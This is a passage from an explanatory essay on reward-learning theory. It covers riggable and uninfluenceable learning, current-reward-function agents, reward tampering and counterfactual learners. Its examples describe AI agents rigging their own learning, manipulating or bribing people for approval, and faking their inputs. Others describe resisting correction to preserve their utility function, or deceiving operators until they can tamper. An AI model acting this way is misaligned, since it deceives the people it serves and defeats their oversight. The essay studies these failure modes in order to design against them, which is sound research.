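A household robot in *Reward function learning*, an earlier pair of posts, illustrates the second way. The robot doesn't know whether its job is cooking or washing, and it can settle the question itself by pushing one of two levers. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas for a reward of 1, then push the lever for cooking. A penalty of 0.2 for moving around reduces the total to 0.8. If it stopped after cooking, it would still be only half sure that cooking was its job, and its expected reward would be 0.45. Pushing the lever afterwards makes the pizzas it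 has already cooked count. An AI that flooded a valley and then won people's approval would be doing the same thing.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable

A learning process is riggable if the agent can shift its expected result by choosing different actions. To make this exact, Armstrong and colleagues first define the average reward function after a history:

*e*(*h*) = sum over *R* of *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) × *R*

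If the agent is undecided between two reward functions, for example, *e*(*h*) is half of one plus half of the other. The process is unriggable if the following sum is the same for every policy *π*:

sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | *π*, *ξ*) × *e*(*h*)

This condition must hold at the start and from any later point the agent might reach. It is conservation of expected evidence applied to reward functions.

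A process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment. Formally, there must be some rule *η* that says how likely each reward function is to be correct in each environment, such that for every reward function and history:

*P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*) = sum over *μ* of *P*(*R* | *η*, *μ*) × *P*(*μ* | *h*, *ξ*)

On the right-hand side, the history affects only how likely the agent thinks each environment is. Given the environment, the agent's past actions make no further difference to which reward function is correct.

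Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Whatever the agent does, its expected later beliefs about the environment equal its present ones. Its beliefs about reward functions depend only on its beliefs about the environment, so the expected value of its reward beliefs can't depend on its policy either.

### Banker or doctor

In the paper's main example, a child asks either the mother or the father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and takes the answer as final. The banker's reward function gives 10 after any history and the doctor's gives 1, so the child gets more reward if the answer is "banker". The three cases below have the same learning process and differ only in the child's beliefs about the parents.

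| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

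When the parents agree, *η* is easy to state. The banker's function is correct in the world where both would say "banker", and the doctor's is correct in the world where both would say "doctor". The child can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

When the child is sure that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it picks its career by picking which parent to ask. It asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of the 1 it would have gotten from the father's answer.

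In the middle case, which is less obvious, the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent, so it has no reason to prefer one. But suppose there were a rule *η* behind the process, and consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". After hearing "banker" from the mother, the child is certain it should be a banker, though it can't tell this world from the one where both parents would say "banker". So *η* must make the banker's function correct in both worlds. By the same reasoning, because the child would be certain it should be a doctor after hearing "doctor" from the father, *η* must also make the doctor's function correct in the world where the parents disagree. *η* can't do both, so no fact settles the right career in that world until the child chooses whom to ask.

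Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggests comparing unriggability and uninfluenceability to the effects of a treatment. A drug that helps half of its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, though it affects every patient. In the middle case, switching from the mother to the father turns a banker into a doctor in one world and a doctor into a banker in another. These effects cancel on average, so the process is unriggable, but it is not uninfluenceable because that would require the switch to have no effect in either world.

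### When the average stays put

An agent can exploit an unriggable process without changing the average reward function. In the paper's chess example, a coin flip decides which side the agent plays, and it normally gets a reward of 1 if that side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. If it then plays white, it gets its reward when black wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and loses.

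Rohin Shah gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter. A student could manipulate a teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects, without changing the overall mix of deadlines. Similarly, an AI in charge of many valleys could leave the share of people who approve of flooding unchanged, but arrange for the approval to come from the valleys that are cheapest to flood.

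Armstrong had already described a related gap, involving statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the AI can produce three of the easy item or one of the hard item, and will learn before it acts whether cake or death is the easy one. Since it is undecided about which is right, it plans to produce three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable source tells it that the right item is the hard one, so it will now produce one of that item, worth 1. Its confidence that cake is right is still 50%, but it would have preferred not to hear the news.

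Armstrong's fix was to require that the condition hold given any fact. If the AI would learn by asking that the right thing is the hard one, it must already believe this even if it doesn't ask. He admitted that it was unclear how to design such an agent and that the condition might be too strong to be useful.

A process that is unriggable but still influenceable also tends to become riggable when the system gets extra information. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an example. In the middle case above, the process is unriggable because the child thinks the two ways for the parents to disagree are equally likely. If the child finds a diary showing that the mother will say "banker", they are no longer equally likely. Asking the mother is now worth 10 and asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. This kind of unriggability is therefore a weak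 safeguard for an AI that keeps learning about the people around it.

### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Even so, unriggability and uninfluenceability are close mathematically. Theorem 4 states that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history. Observations also have the same probabilities under both processes, so an agent's best policy is the same. The proof may need a larger set of possible environments than the original.

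The diary post explains this with a ghost that possesses whichever parent the child has chosen and gives its own opinion. The child hears "banker" and "doctor" as often as before, but both parents' answers now depend on a single fact, the ghost's opinion. Reading a diary kept by the ghost would change the child's expectations about both parents' answers equally, so the process would remain unriggable.

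Armstrong and colleagues also give a version without a ghost, in which *B* is the banker's reward function and *D* is the doctor's. The correct function is 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* if both parents would say "banker", 1.5*D* − 0.5*B* if both would say "doctor", and 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", there is an even chance that the father would agree. The average of 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* and 0.5*B* + 0.5*D* is *B*, as the original process requires. The same calculation gives the required function for the other three histories.

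The theorem holds because *η* can be chosen so freely. There are usually many more possible environments than histories, so we can assign reward functions to the environments in a way that makes the averages match. But nobody in the example considered 1.5*B* − 0.5*D* a candidate for the right reward function. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the paper, adds that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. For the chess agent, these would be worlds where the coin lands differently because the agent chose to swap the rewards. Theorem 4 therefore shows that some possible fact could serve as the standard, but not that the agent is learning the standard its designers meant.

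### Accepting a certain loss

Worse, a riggable process can lead the agent to choose an option that every reward function it is considering ranks below the same alternative. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother now lowers the score by 1 under both reward functions. By the banker's function, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father 10. By the doctor's, they score 0 and 1. Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. But the child compares the 9 it will get from asking the mother and becoming a banker with the 1 it will get from asking the father and becoming a doctor, so it asks the mother.

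Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They state in Proposition 6 that an agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable and it maximises the value defined above.

The proof sets a pass mark for each reward function, between the better plan's score and the worse plan's. In the example, this could be 9.5 for the banker's function and 0.5 for the doctor's. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each plan leads to each function half the time, so the average pass mark is 5 for both plans. The child asks the father because that plan averages 5.5, above the pass mark, while asking the mother averages 4.5, below it.

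In the riggable case, the pass mark depends on which parent the agent asks. Asking the mother scores 9, below the pass mark of 9.5, while asking the father scores 1, above the pass mark of 0.5. The agent ignores the pass marks and asks the mother because that scores higher.

Theorem 7 shows that a process is riggable if and only if someone could replace its reward functions, leaving the rest of the process unchanged, in a way that makes the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The replacement must preserve averages, so that a half-and-half mixture of two old functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

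To prove it, Armstrong and colleagues take a point at which two actions lead to different average reward functions. They choose replacement reward functions that all score the first action 1 below the second. The function the agent expects to learn after the first action scores that action 1 and the second action 2. The function it expects to learn after the second action scores the first −1 and the second 0. The agent takes the first action because it compares 1 for the first with 0 for the second, although both functions score the second action higher. Conversely, an unriggable process stays unriggable after any such replacement, so by Proposition 6 it never leads to a certain loss.

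The theorem allows for riggable agents that never sacrifice reward. In the example, the child loses nothing by either standard when asking the mother carries no penalty. But designers can't rely on a riggable process to prevent such losses, because whether they occur depends on which reward functions the process selects between.

### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the parent example in a small grid. Money is one square north of the agent's starting square, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west, and the mother is two squares east. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 if the agent should be a banker, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 if it should be a doctor, and every move subtracts 0.1. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer is final. If it never asks, it remains undecided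 between the careers.

The benchmark is a counterfactual agent, which pursues whatever it would have been told if it had gone straight to the mother, so her word counts as the truth about the right career. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. The researchers averaged 1,000 training runs for each set-up.

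| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own valuation | Value by the mother's word | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
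| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent takes five moves to do what the counterfactual agent does in one. The mother always says "banker", but the agent becomes certain only when it hears her say it, so it has to go and ask. This is a guaranteed loss of the kind in Theorem 7, because going straight to the money would have been better under either reward function.

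Refusing to ask does more harm. When both parents would say "doctor", asking the father and fetching the stethoscope would be worth 0.7. If the agent stays undecided and goes to the money instead, it credits itself with 4.9, which is half of 10 minus 0.1 for the move. But it should be a doctor, so the money is worth nothing and it ends up with −0.1.

In the third case the process is unriggable, and the agent goes to the father because he is nearer. It values this at 5.2. But half the time he disagrees with the mother, and then the agent gets only the −0.3 for its three moves, so its true average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and gets 5.0. The shorter trip is harmless only when the parents are sure to agree.

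The numbers follow from the set-up and could have been worked out by hand. The experiments also show that a simple learner finds these policies by trial and error, without anyone programming it to avoid questions or favour one parent. Such a small world can't show how often larger systems would do the same.

### A fixed standard with a riggable rule

The fixed standard of rightness has the structure of an uninfluenceable process. What people were disposed to approve of at the set date, *D*(0), is a fact about the environment that the AI's later actions can't alter. So *η* can assign to each possible environment, as the correct reward function, the one that scores histories by what people with those dispositions would approve of. Armstrong says something similar about Everitt and Hutter's model of reward tampering, in which the user's true reward function is essentially part of the environment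 from the agent's perspective.

But *η* describes the standard, and the AI acts on *ρ*, its rule for getting from a history to a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable only if *ρ* works by way of *η*. In an example from Shah, Alice's preference is fixed but the rule is still riggable. She prefers either apples or bananas, and a robot infers which from the fruit she eats. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws away the bananas. Alice eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she prefers apples.

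The same can happen in the valley. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people with the dispositions *D*(0) would approve of the flooding. The inhabitants will answer accurately if the AI asks them today, but they will all say yes after ten years of broadcasts. Under a rule that takes their last answer as correct, the AI's expected confidence that flooding is right is 10% if it asks today and 100% if it broadcasts first, so the rule is riggable. If the AI instead treats the answers as clues to *D*(0), its expected confidence is 10% either way. The builders of both AIs might have used the same definition of "right".

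*Learning and manipulating learning* uses a coin to show that a learning rule can be rigged whether or not the right answer is fixed. Someone tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock. You can look at it in an hour, and you have to predict which face will be showing an hour after that. You start at 50-50 and then go by the face you last saw. This looks like ordinary learning, but you can also turn the coin over. If you turn it to heads, you will be right to predict heads. If the question is instead how the coin first landed, you learn nothing about that by turning it over, and going by the last face you saw will mislead you. You can rig the rule in both cases, but when the question is about the past, the rigged answer is wrong.

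More cautious rules can also be riggable. In the same post, an AI meets two guards, one of whom always lies, and has to learn from them whether people prefer cake or death. Under one rule, the AI works out which guard is truthful and, once sure, asks that guard and believes the answer. Suppose the AI is nearly sure which guard is truthful and expects to hear "cake", but death would be easier to supply. The rule doesn't require it to update until it is completely sure, so it can leave without asking, or take control of the guard and force the other answer. A rule that counted people's approval only after the AI had certified them as calm and well informed would have the same weakness, because the AI could delay certifying them until they were going to say yes.

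Shah thinks the problem comes from training an AI to act well while leaving its updating rule unchanged, so the acting part learns to manipulate the updating part. He would have the AI maximise the reward it expects under its initial beliefs, as the robot does in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paperclip game. He argues that an AI that does this optimally won't rig its learning relative to those beliefs. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong agrees that there is no rigging if the beliefs concern things truly beyond the AI's influence. He worries that other designs look just like this one. An AI that starts at 50-50 between cake and death, then updates on what the programmer says, seems to have initial beliefs and a way of revising them, but its learning is entirely riggable.

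### Uninfluenceable is not enough

A system can still learn the wrong thing from an uninfluenceable process. In the second part of *Reward function learning*, the household robot can learn its job from an adult or from an infant who answers at random. "Do what the adult wants" is uninfluenceable, but so is "do the opposite of what the adult wants", and so is "do what the infant says" if the infant's answer is already settled. A process that never learns anything is also uninfluenceable.

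A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose reward function, fixed from the start, counts how often its human teacher smiles. The agent has nothing to learn, so its learning process is trivially uninfluenceable, but it still has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that makes people smile.

A non-rigid account of rightness can be written as a reward function that scores each act by whether the people around at the time approve of it. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he initially rates at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If Bob's view at each moment sets the score for that moment, over more than two steps the AI does best by showing him conspiracy theories every time. It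 can know all this from the start, so it has no need to rig anything. If his initial view sets the score throughout, the AI does best by never showing him any.

Rigidification keeps later approval from making an act right, while an uninfluenceable learning process keeps the AI from steering its own conclusions about what is right. The smile-counting agent has only the uninfluenceable process, and an AI that is meant to serve *D*(0) but takes people's last answer as correct has only rigidification.

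Even both together leave the AI some reasons to seek people's approval. In Armstrong's example, an operation would help a patient, but the AI may not perform it without consent. If people at the set date would approve of operating only if the patient consents, consent helps make the operation right, and the AI has a legitimate reason to try to persuade the patient. The fixed standard then has to distinguish genuine consent from consent obtained by improper means.

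### Changing the process while it runs

The first part of *Reward function learning* compares two instructions for an AI that doesn't know what is right. The first is to look it up on a list the AI can only read. The second is to look it up on a list the AI can also write on, or to ask the programmer. The difference is easy to overlook, and a read-only list can become writable as the AI grows more powerful.

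Designers sometimes want to be able to change the list, because they may find out after a year that they described the conditions *C*(0) badly or left out people whose approval should have counted. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. What people decide to change depends on what they have seen and heard, which the AI influences. To make a process unriggable, its designers therefore have to define a great deal rigorously in advance, including, for a process as simple as "ask a parent", what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

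People can still correct the AI's conclusions. If they say it has misjudged what people at the set date would approve of, an uninfluenceable process can treat that as further evidence about *D*(0). The warning applies to changes to *η* or the updating rule, because an AI that expected its designers to revise either one could gain by influencing the revision, just as the child gains by choosing which parent to ask.

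Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to specify and to modify at run time. The earlier posts had suggested tolerating a little rigging in exchange for other benefits, because nearly anything that relies on human feedback is riggable to some degree.

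## The case for acting on the standard the system holds now

Current-reward-function optimization, a proposal older than uninfluenceable learning, changes how the agent plans and leaves the learning process as it is. The agent scores every future outcome with the reward function it has now, even if it expects to have a different one by then, so it gains nothing by arranging to have an easier one to satisfy later.

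### Which function does the scoring

Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The code includes the program's utility function, which determines what counts as useful. The program can replace this function only with one that is provably better according to the old one.

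Suppose an agent at time *k* is planning ahead to time *m*. Let *S*(*t*) be the state of the world at time *t*, and Θ(*t*) the reward function in force at that time. A standard reinforcement learner, which tries to collect as much reward as it can, maximises:

sum over *t* from *k* + 1 to *m* of *R*(*S*(*t*); Θ(*t*))

A current-function agent maximises:

sum over *t* from *k* + 1 to *m* of *R*(*S*(*t*); Θ(*k*))

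The only difference is that Θ(*k*) replaces Θ(*t*). The standard learner can raise its total by improving the state of the world or by changing the function that will score it. The current-function agent can only do the first, because Θ(*k*) is already in place when it acts. To do this, it needs a model of the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes how the agent simulates where each policy would lead and then scores the simulated states.

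*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. The agent discovers a bug that lets it type a command to make its utility function always return the maximum. If it scores the future with the function it will have then, typing the command is optimal. If it uses its present function, it leaves the bug alone because it foresees that its later self would have no reason to win and would play worse chess.

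The risk is greater with a more capable standard learner. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the prospect of one day tampering with its reward would give such an agent reason to preserve itself and deceive its operators until it could tamper safely.

### Planning around a change of aim

If a current-function agent's function changes, the agent starts planning with the new one, so it can undo its own work. It might push rocks into a goal area and then clear them out to make room for diamonds. Designers can choose between two ways for the agent to treat such changes when it plans.

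A change-aware agent predicts that its later actions will follow its later utility function. This gives it a reason to keep the function it has, since a later self with the same aims will do more to achieve them. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions for this reason. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a robot that values winning at chess and would resist being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

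A change-blind agent plans as if it would always choose its actions by its present function, so it has no reason to prevent a change to that function or to bring one about. If people do change the function, the agent plans with the new one from then on. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues saw this as a fault, because such an agent could accidentally ruin its own function and see no loss in doing so. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, they write that whether to design agents this way depends on whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting people change it.

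Designers may also end up with a change-blind or change-aware agent without choosing to. Q-learning, which Armstrong and colleagues used in their gridworld, may naturally produce change-blind agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may produce change-aware ones.

### What the guarantees assume

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the only reason a change-aware agent may have to influence its reward function is to preserve it (Claim 2), and that a change-blind agent has no reason to influence it at all (Claim 3).

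Both claims assume that the function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, mentions an exception to goal preservation where this assumption fails. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show the function to its opponent to deter it. Similarly, if regulators read an AI's account of what is right before deciding whether to license it, the AI could gain by changing that account to please them.

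Both claims also assume that the function scores the state of the world, not which function the agent has. Omohundro gives an odd example that breaks this assumption, in which utility is the length of time that the agent's stored utility function is zero. The best way to maximise that utility is to overwrite the stored function with zero.

Claim 2 also requires that changes to the function give no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, a change-aware agent might alter its function just to learn from how its users react. This assumption is unnecessary for a change-blind agent that plans as though its later self would never look at the later function.

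### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the designs in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent's reward is:

(diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area)

By mistake, the diamond weight starts at −1 and the rock weight at +1. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both. Each weight also has its own square, and stepping on it flips that weight between +1 and −1. The user stands directly below the agent's starting square. The shortest way to the rocks and diamonds goes through the user's square, but the agent can walk around it.

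| Design | What an optimal agent does about the weights | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Change-aware current-function agent | Avoids the user and the weights | Rocks |
| Change-blind current-function agent | Walks through the user, who corrects them | Diamonds |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
| Counterfactual learner | Works out how the user would have set them | Diamonds |

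The standard learner changes the weights so that everything it can push raises its score. The change-aware agent scores the future with the mistaken weights, which give +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. It foresees that if it meets the user, it will spend the rest of its time pushing diamonds, so it walks around the user. It also leaves the weights alone, because flipping the diamond weight would lead it to gather diamonds later.

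The change-blind agent expects to gather rocks whichever way it walks, so it takes the shorter path, where it meets the user. It then gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. But if the user were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would gather rocks.

The direct learner is trying to find out which weights are right, so it has a reason to go to the user, provided it knows that the user is trustworthy. The counterfactual learner has already learned how the user sets the weights, and it predicts which weights an agent would have ended up with if that agent had gone straight to the user and stayed there.

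### Acting on a present estimate of rightness

An AI built this way acts on its current best estimate of what people with dispositions *D*(0) would approve of. Suppose it treats the inhabitants' last answer as correct, as the earlier AI did, so that broadcasts would raise its confidence that flooding is right from 10% to 100%. If flooding is worth 10 when right and −10 when wrong, its expected value would rise from −8 to 10. But the AI evaluates the whole plan using its current estimate, under which the flood at the end is still worth −8, so it has no reason to start the broadcasts.

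The broadcasts could still happen for another reason, such as selling electricity. A change-aware AI would try to stop them, since they would lead its later self to flood the valley. A change-blind AI would not, and in the tenth year it would adopt the new estimate and flood the valley. Claim 3 removes a motive for tampering, but it doesn't keep the estimate accurate.

The two kinds of agent also treat questions differently. In the earlier choice, act A is worth 10 if right and act B is worth 1 if right. Suppose a current-function agent's estimate will follow whatever people tell it. The direct learner's values are included for comparison.

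| | Doesn't ask | Asks honestly | Presses for "A" |
|---|---|---|---|

| Direct learner expects | 5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| Change-aware agent expects | 5 | 2.75 | 5 |
| Change-blind agent expects | 5 | 5 | 5 |

By the present estimate, doing A is worth 5 and doing B is worth 0.5. The change-aware agent foresees that an honest answer has an even chance of making it do B, so it values asking at 2.75, the average of the two. It would prefer not to ask and, if it must, would rather press people than hear an honest answer. The AI in the cake-or-death example made the same mistake when it judged its later actions by the values it had before asking. Everitt and colleagues noted in 2016 that, more generally, if learning works by changing an agent's utility function, an agent that anticipates the change will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

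The change-blind agent expects to do A whatever people say, so it values all three options at 5. It therefore has no reason either to distort people's answers or to keep them honest. If pressing people were slightly easier than asking them properly, it would press them, unless it currently judged pressing to be wrong.

A programmer can easily build this agent by accident. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer trying to build a direct learner may be tempted to score simulated futures with the best guess from the data so far, which produces a change-blind agent. To get a direct learner, the programmer has to make the scoring take account of what the agent would learn during each simulated future.

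### What the AI gains and loses

The change-blind design does have advantages over direct learning. The AI has no motive to interrogate anyone, because it places no value on learning more about what is right. It also uses the corrected version when people correct its function, whereas a direct learner may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative if its likelihood model (its assumptions about how people's answers relate to what is right) is wrong.

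The drawback is that the AI doesn't prepare for correction. Suppose it is 60% sure that flooding the valley is right, and a survey next week will settle the question. Flooding is worth 6 − 4 = 2 by its present estimate, so it has no reason to wait. A direct learner would see that waiting is worth 6, because it would then flood the valley only if that turned out to be right. The change-blind AI would also accept the survey's result, but it might have already flooded the valley by then.

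The drawback of a change-aware AI is that it resists correction. If its designers forgot to count some group's approval, it would resist their attempt to fix this, much as Omohundro's robot resists a switch to checkers. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call reward lock-in, for a system that scores everything by a person's initial preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it scores best by showing him conspiracy theories forever and drawing him back in if he recovers. Rigidification is meant to lock in *D*(0) itself, not an AI's first estimate of it.

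Keeping the scoring function fixed also doesn't stop an agent from changing people as a means to an end. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. A system that scores his life by this ambition urges him to become one. He hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him. Derek's later unhappiness doesn't affect the score, so the system has no reason to avoid causing it.

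Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise, in which an agent uses direct or counterfactual learning but is blind to changes in the learning process. This agent would wait for next week's survey, because it plans for what its present process will learn, but it would not try to stop people from replacing that process. If the learning went wrong, they could install a process that always returns the function currently in force, which would leave them with an ordinary change-blind agent. Designers could also revise a bad description of the conditions *C*(0) after a year. The AI would have no reason to steer the revision, as long as the assumptions behind Claim 3 held for the learning process too.

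### Feeding a fixed function false inputs

An agent that leaves its reward function alone may still tamper with the information that goes into it. The 2016 result about the chess agent, for example, doesn't rule out the agent modifying the chessboard program so that it appears to be winning. Omohundro describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. If its utility function rewards a higher count, the robot can increase the number directly instead of playing chess.

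Everitt and colleagues show the problem in a second version of the grid. The reward function now counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area, and the agent can see only four squares at a time. Each time the agent steps on a certain square, it adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to a camera lens, and the fakes stay in view wherever it goes. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four squares of the view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area, which doesn't require moving any real diamonds.

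Current-function optimization can't prevent an AI from manipulating the evidence about what is right, because the function stays the same throughout. Suppose designers want their AI to do what people with dispositions *D*(0) would approve of, but write a function that gives 10 for the flooding if the inhabitants say they approve and −10 if they don't. The AI can pay every inhabitant to say yes, and its present function will give that future a score of 10.

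An agent has less incentive to fake the observations its reward function uses if it relies on those same observations itself, because faking them would deprive it of information. But an AI that learns about the valley from satellites and is scored by a survey could corrupt the survey without losing any information about the valley.

Designers can make the reward function depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, so that an agent that has tampered gets no reward. Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. In the grid, the function could reward only an agent that takes one step up, steps to the right and then stops. But designers who could write down the correct sequence of actions would hardly need a reward function.

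### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2011) proposed the more practical remedy of scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. He was responding to the delusion box, an imaginary device that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the model. He compares this to his concern for his dogs. He cannot see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. A film of happy dogs would not change that judgement, because he knows that films are make-believe.

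In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent earns 1 whenever its last action matches an on-off variable in the world. The variable takes a new random value every fourth step and stays the same in between. The agent can watch the variable or overwrite its own view of it. If it watches, it is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

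For this to work, the agent's model has to distinguish the variable from the agent's view of it. The agent can learn the difference by overwriting its view for a step or two and then stopping. The old value comes back, so something outside the view must have kept it. Similarly, in Everitt and colleagues' grid, trying to add a fifth fake removes all the fakes and reveals the real squares again. Keeping track of the real diamonds therefore helps a model predict what the agent will see next.

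Hibbard argues from examples, not a general proof, and he acknowledges a gap in the argument. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it has no reason to protect its observations. The designers also have to describe what they care about in terms that will match a model the agent hasn't learned yet. For example, Hibbard imagines a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy. The agent has to find John Smith and his health in its own model, and it may fail.

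Changes to the model can also alter what a reward function rewards. One model might record 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would then reward the opposite behaviour. As before, Everitt and colleagues find a choice between a change-aware agent, which may try to preserve its old model, and a change-blind one, which has no reason to interfere with updates.

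Accurate beliefs also don't help if the function rewards the wrong thing. Everitt and Hutter observe that some utility functions directly favour self-delusion, such as one that equals the reward signal after any tampering. Likewise, if an AI's function counts how many people in the valley said yes, the AI will still give itself full marks when it knows it paid for every "yes".

Everitt and colleagues combine these remedies in one design. The agent scores its beliefs with its present reward function and model, and does not account for future changes to either. Under their assumptions, such an agent has no reason to tamper with the reward function or its inputs. They leave it to others to test practical versions and to specify a good reward function.

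For rightness, a good function would have to score the AI's beliefs about what people with dispositions *D*(0) would approve of. This should work fairly well against bribery. Bribes change people's answers only while the AI pays, so a model that predicts the answers has to distinguish what people say from what they approve of. The broadcasts change the answers permanently, so a model could then predict everything the inhabitants will say without representing *D*(0). To distinguish what the inhabitants say from what people with *D*(0) would approve of, the AI would need evidence that the broadcasts hadn't affected.

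## The case for relying on people the system has not influenced

An AI cannot influence some of the evidence about the fixed standard, such as letters and votes from before it started running. In principle, the evidence also includes what people would have said if the AI had never started. Several researchers have proposed basing an AI's goal on these earlier or hypothetical people. Even if the AI then persuaded everyone it met, the answer it is looking for would stay the same.

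### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the idea with an envelope that holds a reward function. If designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward function that was in the envelope an hour ago, and the agent obeys properly, its learning process is uninfluenceable, since it can only discover what was there. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write that function itself.

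The designers could instead tell the agent to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had not turned the agent on. This makes the process uninfluenceable again. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what someone else would have put there.

The dated definition of rightness is like an envelope from an hour ago, and the undated definition is like one that anybody can fill later. Imagining the agent switched off differs from both, because people still get the extra hour, in which they may learn something, and lose only the agent's influence. Suppose a power company would have run its own ten years of broadcasts in the valley. The inhabitants would then have come to approve of the flooding without the AI, and an AI following this instruction would flood the valley. That is still wrong by the fixed standard,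 so what people would have said without the AI is better treated as evidence about *D*(0) than as a replacement for it.

### Choosing a default

The same trick works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, *π*₀, such as staying off or asking one question and then stopping. For each environment *μ*, they define the correct reward function by what the original process *ρ* would have concluded if the agent had followed the default:

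*P*(*R* | *η*₀, *μ*) = sum over *h* of *P*(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) × *P*(*R* | *h*, *ρ*)

The histories on the right are those the default would have produced, so they do not include the agent's real actions, and the result is uninfluenceable.

This also fixes the problem with the cake-or-death AI, which updated when it heard an answer but not when it predicted one. A counterfactual learner treats knowing what the programmer would say the same as hearing it.

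However, the result now depends heavily on the default. Take the child whose mother would say "banker" and whose father would say "doctor". The child should be a banker if the default is to ask the mother, a doctor if it is to ask the father, and either with probability one half if it is to toss a coin. The child can't influence any of these processes, but by choosing the default the designers have picked its career, perhaps without noticing.

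A default of doing nothing may leave the AI with nothing to learn, even though it seems the safest. If nobody would have asked the inhabitants about the flooding, a process that relies on their answers would have produced no conclusion about it. A more useful default would be to ask them, but then the designers have to decide how to word the question and what to tell the inhabitants first, which means settling in advance much of what separates a fair question from a leading one.

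Everitt and colleagues draw the design as two copies of the world. In the first, the agent acts as it really does, and in the second it follows a safe default policy. The reward depends on the state of the first copy, but the reward function comes from the second, which the agent's real decisions cannot affect. Their Claim 5 is that the agent's only possible reason to influence its actual reward function is to learn more about the one it would have had under the default policy. The claim relies on the same assumptions as the one about change-aware agents.

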